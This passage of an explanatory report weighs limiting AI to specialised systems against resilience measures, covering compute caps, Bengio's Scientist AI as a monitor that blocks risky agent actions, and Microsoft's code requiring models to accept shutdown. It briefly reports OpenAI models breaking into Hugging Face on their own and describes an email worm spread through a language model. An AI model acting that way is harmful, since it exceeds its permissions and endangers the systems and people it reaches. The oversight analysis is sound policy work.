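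He would make such systems expensive to build by holding their developers strictly liable, so that they pay for any harm the system causes even if nobody can show they were careless. A company could avoid strict liability by proving that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that people can reliably control it. He would also cap the computation behind any model's output at 10^27 calculations, and a model's running speed at 10^20 calculations per second. Specialised chips could help enforce the caps by stopping after a set amount of work until somebody renews their licence.

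Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to recognise images at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, the computation needed would fall about 16-fold in three years, and regulators would have to lower a cap of 10^27 calculations to roughly 6 × 10^25 to hold capability steady. Aguirre admits that if the most capable models improve this fast, a computation limit will not be useful for very long.

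In October 2025 his institute, the Future of Life Institute, made a simpler demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that they could build such AI safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. They include five Nobel laureates and major figures from both the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The organisers' own poll found that 64 per cent of people agreed and 5 per cent favoured the status quo, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

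The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* supports AI tools that could help solve pressing problems but opposes superintelligence. The line between the two is hard to draw. A laboratory might learn that a model outperforms everyone only by testing it after training, when the superintelligence that the signatories want to prevent would already exist. A cap on computation is easier to check, just as a fourteen-day limit on embryo research is easier to check than one based on stage of development. But computation is only a rough measure of capability, so a cap could stop a harmless model and miss a dangerous one that was trained efficiently.

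A narrow system can also do great harm. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed a program that normally steers drug design away from toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The program could not hold a conversation or write an essay. Aguirre accepts that narrow systems can be dangerous, and he would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it were narrow and passive. Recommendation systems are also narrow, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues think they can threaten democracies when they amplify hate speech.

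The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits Aguirre's account, since OpenAI's models were capable, general and acting by themselves. However, a system trained only to hack could presumably have broken in too, because the break-in depended on skill at attacking computers combined with the freedom to act. Generality adds to the risk by making it harder to foresee what a system might try, but the safety argument supports limits on autonomy more clearly than limits on the range of subjects a model can handle.

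### Whether finite resources favour specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks (2026), argues for specialised AI on grounds of efficiency. It first argues that even human intelligence is not general. According to the paper, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only in comparison with other people, since computer programs beat him easily, and people feel that their intelligence is general because they do not notice the tasks they cannot do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has objected that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that all three are always limited.

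Goldfeder and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machines. If a system divides a fixed budget equally among 100 unrelated tasks, each gets 1 per cent, so a specialist with the same budget should do better at its one task. Tasks can also interfere with each other during training, which researchers call negative transfer. Many large models now send each piece of text through only a few of their sub-networks, and Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that specialists work better.

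They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. This supports their case less than it may seem to, because the theorem averages over all possible problems, including those with no pattern. If every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely, no way of predicting the next toss beats any other. Real tasks have patterns, and some recur across tasks. A model that learns to follow a long argument in a legal judgment may need less training to follow one in a medical paper, so the two tasks do not simply split the model's resources.

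Learning several things together can help even when they are unrelated, as a statistical result called Stein's paradox shows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues present it as an argument against their own side. In its simplest version, someone measures three or more quantities, each with a typical error of one unit. Multiplying every measurement by 1 − (p − 2)/S, where p is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared measurements, gives a smaller total squared error on average than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are. If the measurements are 2, 3 and 6, S is 49, so each shrinks by about 2 per cent.

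But Stein's paradox guarantees an improvement only in the total error, and one of the estimates can get worse. Better results on other tasks don't help a hospital that needs to find tumours. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the general method may need far more computation, and that pooled data may be unsafe to learn from. General models learn from huge collections of web pages, where it is hard to spot private information or pages planted to corrupt the model. The digit puzzles that networks could solve only after practising easier ones also suggest that breadth can help, though nobody knows how many real jobs resemble those puzzles.

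Over the history of AI, methods that need little knowledge of a particular field have mostly done better. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* recounts how developers largely replaced expert systems, which followed hand-written rules and worked only in very narrow applications, with more effective deep learning. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that methods that use growing computing power tend to beat hand-built expertise. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they think such a system will still benefit from training on proteins alone. The success of deep learning supports only the first of these two claims.

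Aguirre suggests a compromise in a footnote. A developer with a fixed amount of computation might use half for general training and half for training on a narrow range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman at those tasks and have near-human general ability elsewhere. Many companies already do something similar when they adapt a general model to one kind of work.

Goldfeder and colleagues do not propose a scope limit, despite their paper's title. Their goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. Such a system might change its specialty within days. It would be at least as hard to confine as the general models they criticise, so their proposal does not support limiting AI for safety.

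### General models and specialists in 2026

The favourite example of successful specialised AI is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shape a protein folds into. It was far more accurate than earlier methods, and two of its creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Aguirre notes that it used only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. This makes it a very efficient tool for a laboratory that wants to know a protein's shape.

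In mathematics, general models have overtaken the specialists. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, one of them for geometry. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The next month Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been an open conjecture since the late 1970s. In a blog post titled "VP ≠ VNP", the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in the field so far.

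These proofs count against another of the efficiency group's arguments. LeCun has long objected that a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, so its errors multiply. Long answers then have the same problem as long files sent over a network that loses packets, and checking the result and trying again works for both. This works very well in mathematics because a program can do the checking.

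The comparison is less clear for proteins. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described using its general models to design proteins that would bind to chosen targets. Laboratory tests found signs of binding for all five targets, and UA.News reported that about 11 per cent of the designs worked. Specialised models supplied some of the sequences and helped to choose the candidates. BindCraft, a specialised program built on AlphaFold, had success rates between 10 and 100 per cent on its own targets in 2025. The targets and tests differed, so these figures do not show which is better. OpenAI's result also does not show that a general model could replace AlphaFold, because designing a new protein is a different task from predicting the shape of a known one.

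The results are more modest for robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is remarkable for a model that is not a specialised robot controller, but few people would accept that failure rate in a household robot.

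Goldfeder and colleagues predicted that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry would not match a specialist at folding proteins, unless it became specialised internally. This exception makes the prediction hard to refute, because if a general model does match the specialist, they can say that some part of it must have specialised. They may well be right about what happens inside the model, but regulators and customers care more about what the whole system can do.

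A general model can also use a specialist as a tool. If it can run a chess program, it plays as well as that program, and OpenAI's protein designers worked in a similar way. For a task repeated many times, such as reading postcodes, a specialist will usually be cheaper and easier to test. General models have the advantage when a job draws on several fields or when nobody knows in advance which skills it will need. Much valuable work is like this, so a rule that allowed only specialists would give up much more in 2026 than a few years earlier.

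### Who gains power from general systems

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that pursuing large autonomous systems tends to concentrate power and resources "in an engineering elite". Their reasoning is easier to follow now that only a few companies can afford to train a leading general model. Many firms that once bought software from different suppliers could come to depend on one of these companies.

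El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare this to the company towns of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, where the main employer also owned most of the shops and houses. Someone who fell out with the employer could lose much more than a job. They also cite the 2023 breach of Microsoft's online email service, in which foreign attackers compromised American institutions. Because so many customers use the same connected services, the weakness may have put all of them at risk.

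But a specialised system can concentrate power too. Aladdin, the investment firm BlackRock's software for managing portfolios, handled 21.6 trillion dollars of assets in 2020, and Google earned almost 238 billion dollars from advertising in 2023. Neither business needed general AI. A general model whose weights anyone can download may spread abilities more widely than a specialised model that one company keeps private. Limits on general AI can also concentrate power. If the law lets only a few licensed companies build it, they will have less competition. Aguirre also concedes that his caps would give governments a lot of control over computing.

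The number of tasks a system can perform is a poor guide to how much power its owner has. Competition law and common technical standards address that power more directly than limits on tasks do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues praise the AT Protocol, a set of rules for social media that lets different organisations store users' posts, label harmful ones, choose what to show and make the apps. A user who dislikes how one company does one of these jobs can switch to another and keep the other services.

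### Why users and rivals want general systems

Suppose the bank's customer with the rash is on holiday abroad and needs to understand a doctor's note in another language, claim on the travel insurance and move a flight. With specialised assistants, the customer has to explain the situation to each one and carry details between them. One general assistant would be much easier to use, even if each specialist were slightly better at its own part.

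Businesses also have reasons to prefer integration to specialisation. Contracts between suppliers cost money to write and enforce, and a product such as Microsoft 365 becomes more valuable when its parts work together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge these advantages, but they cite critics who warn that such integration carries risks for society, especially by giving companies market power. They also consider the best-known complaint about specialised work, that repeating one small task all day makes people bored and miserable, but they point out that this is no reason to give an algorithm more varied work.

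They add an old argument from economics in favour of specialists. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. A general model might be better at both sorting post and drafting contracts than a specialised program that uses little computing power. If computing power is scarce, it still makes sense to leave the post to the specialised program and keep the general model for contracts. This argument secures a place for specialists in the economy, but it isn't a reason to do without the general model.

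Competition between countries, like customer demand, favours general AI. A government that allows only specialised AI may fear that a rival will build a general system and gain a decisive military advantage. Aguirre replies that the rival would not keep that advantage, because a superhuman general system would absorb power rather than give it to its builder. He also notes that countries have chosen not to develop cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. But he admits in the same footnote that great powers have seldom let others prevent them from developing a technology they strongly wanted. His plan therefore requires the United States and China each to decide, for its own reasons, that it does not want superintelligence, which is a much bigger step than holding talks about keeping dangerous models from criminals.

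### Designs that stop short of a general agent

Some researchers have tried to keep most of the benefits of general AI without building a system that pursues its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed one such design, which he called comprehensive AI services. Many systems would each perform a limited task and then stop, and some would develop new services when people needed them. To design a hospital, one service might propose floor plans, another check them for fire safety and a third estimate the costs, while people chose between the results. Together the services could do everything people want from a general intelligence.

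That last point is also the weakness of Drexler's design as a limit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that, in principle, any general ability is a combination of many specialised operations. A rule could keep each service to a narrow task without restricting what people do by connecting services. Connecting them can also create new dangers. If a company sends a language model's output directly as email replies, an attacker can use it to spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, even though the language model and the email program are each doing their usual jobs. Aguirre also favours combined systems, but he wants people to be able to follow what passes between the parts.

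Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, proposed a different design with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would understand the world but not act in it. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could help researchers find a drug by predicting the results of experiments. It could also supervise other AI systems by estimating the chance that an agent's action would cause serious harm before the agent carried it out. A program would block the action if the chance was above some limit, say one in a million.

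Critics of such designs object that people tend to turn tools into agents. Doing so takes very little programming. Someone could ask the Scientist AI which step would most increase a shop's sales, have another program carry out that step, give the Scientist AI the result and ask again. Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would win in the market because they act faster and can learn from what they do. A company that makes a person approve every purchase will be slower than a rival that lets its software buy things without approval. Aguirre grants much of this. He writes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and he notes that AI companies informally called 2025 the "year of the agent".

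This objection means that someone has to control how people connect such a system to the outside world. A supplier that keeps the model on its own computers can at least look for customers who run it in a loop, but it cannot do so once they have a copy. Bengio's supervising role is less exposed to the objection because it assumes that agents will exist. But it protects people only from agents whose owners agree to the supervision, and an owner in a hurry may set the limit high.

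Microsoft has proposed something less strict. In late 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, began promoting "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits, serves people and concentrates on particular fields such as medicine. Yet he had earlier written that the coming technologies are powerful because they are general. In September 2026 the company published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). It runs to 37 pages and will guide the development of models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for future models.

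Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Models must accept being shut down, and they must fail at a task if the only way to complete it is to work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). These rules govern how a model should behave, so they don't narrow what it is able to do. Microsoft can also rewrite them without anyone else's agreement, as Google and OpenAI did with their military pledges.

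An earlier Microsoft project suggests that focusing on particular fields may, in practice, mean building a specialised product around a model that can still discuss anything. In 2025 the company announced a diagnostic system that solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult published medical cases. Experienced doctors, who were not allowed to consult books or colleagues, solved 20 per cent. The system had a general language model play a panel of doctors who ordered tests and questioned each other's conclusions, and it performed best with OpenAI's o3.

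### Making society more resilient instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that society should prepare for powerful AI rather than restrict it. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures. If they are right, an intervention designed to stop an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse, since it would do little about ordinary harms such as inequality.

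They use "resilience" to mean, roughly, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into giving away a password. It shows why defending the target is often better than restricting the tool. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud, and a model built only for marketing would write it just as well. An email provider has more information, because it can see where a message came from and how many other people received it. Its filter also works against criminals who use a model that no rule restricts.

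Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), taking faster progress into account. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, which is a large part of their case against relying on restrictions. They want many kinds of defence, centred on resilience, which they consider the most neglected.

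Kapoor and colleagues criticise both those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. Many AI executives belong to the first group. Kapoor and colleagues also include in it some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology. In medicine, an enthusiast may predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe. A rule about which tasks an AI may perform would not help to improve trials in this way.

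They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This gap helps to explain how AI could produce great theorems and disappoint many office managers in the same year. The gap may not last, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

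*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, suggests that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. A better objection is that resilience suits harms that a society can survive and learn from. A bank can refund fraud victims and improve its filters before the next fraud. A society may not get a comparable chance to learn after the release of an engineered virus, or after misjudging superintelligence.

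Resilience and limits can also work together. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences, which protects people whether the customer used a general model, a specialised one or a textbook. Keeping the most dangerous biological knowledge out of widely available models would make such orders less likely. Kapoor and colleagues themselves accept that slowing change can buy valuable time. They object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.
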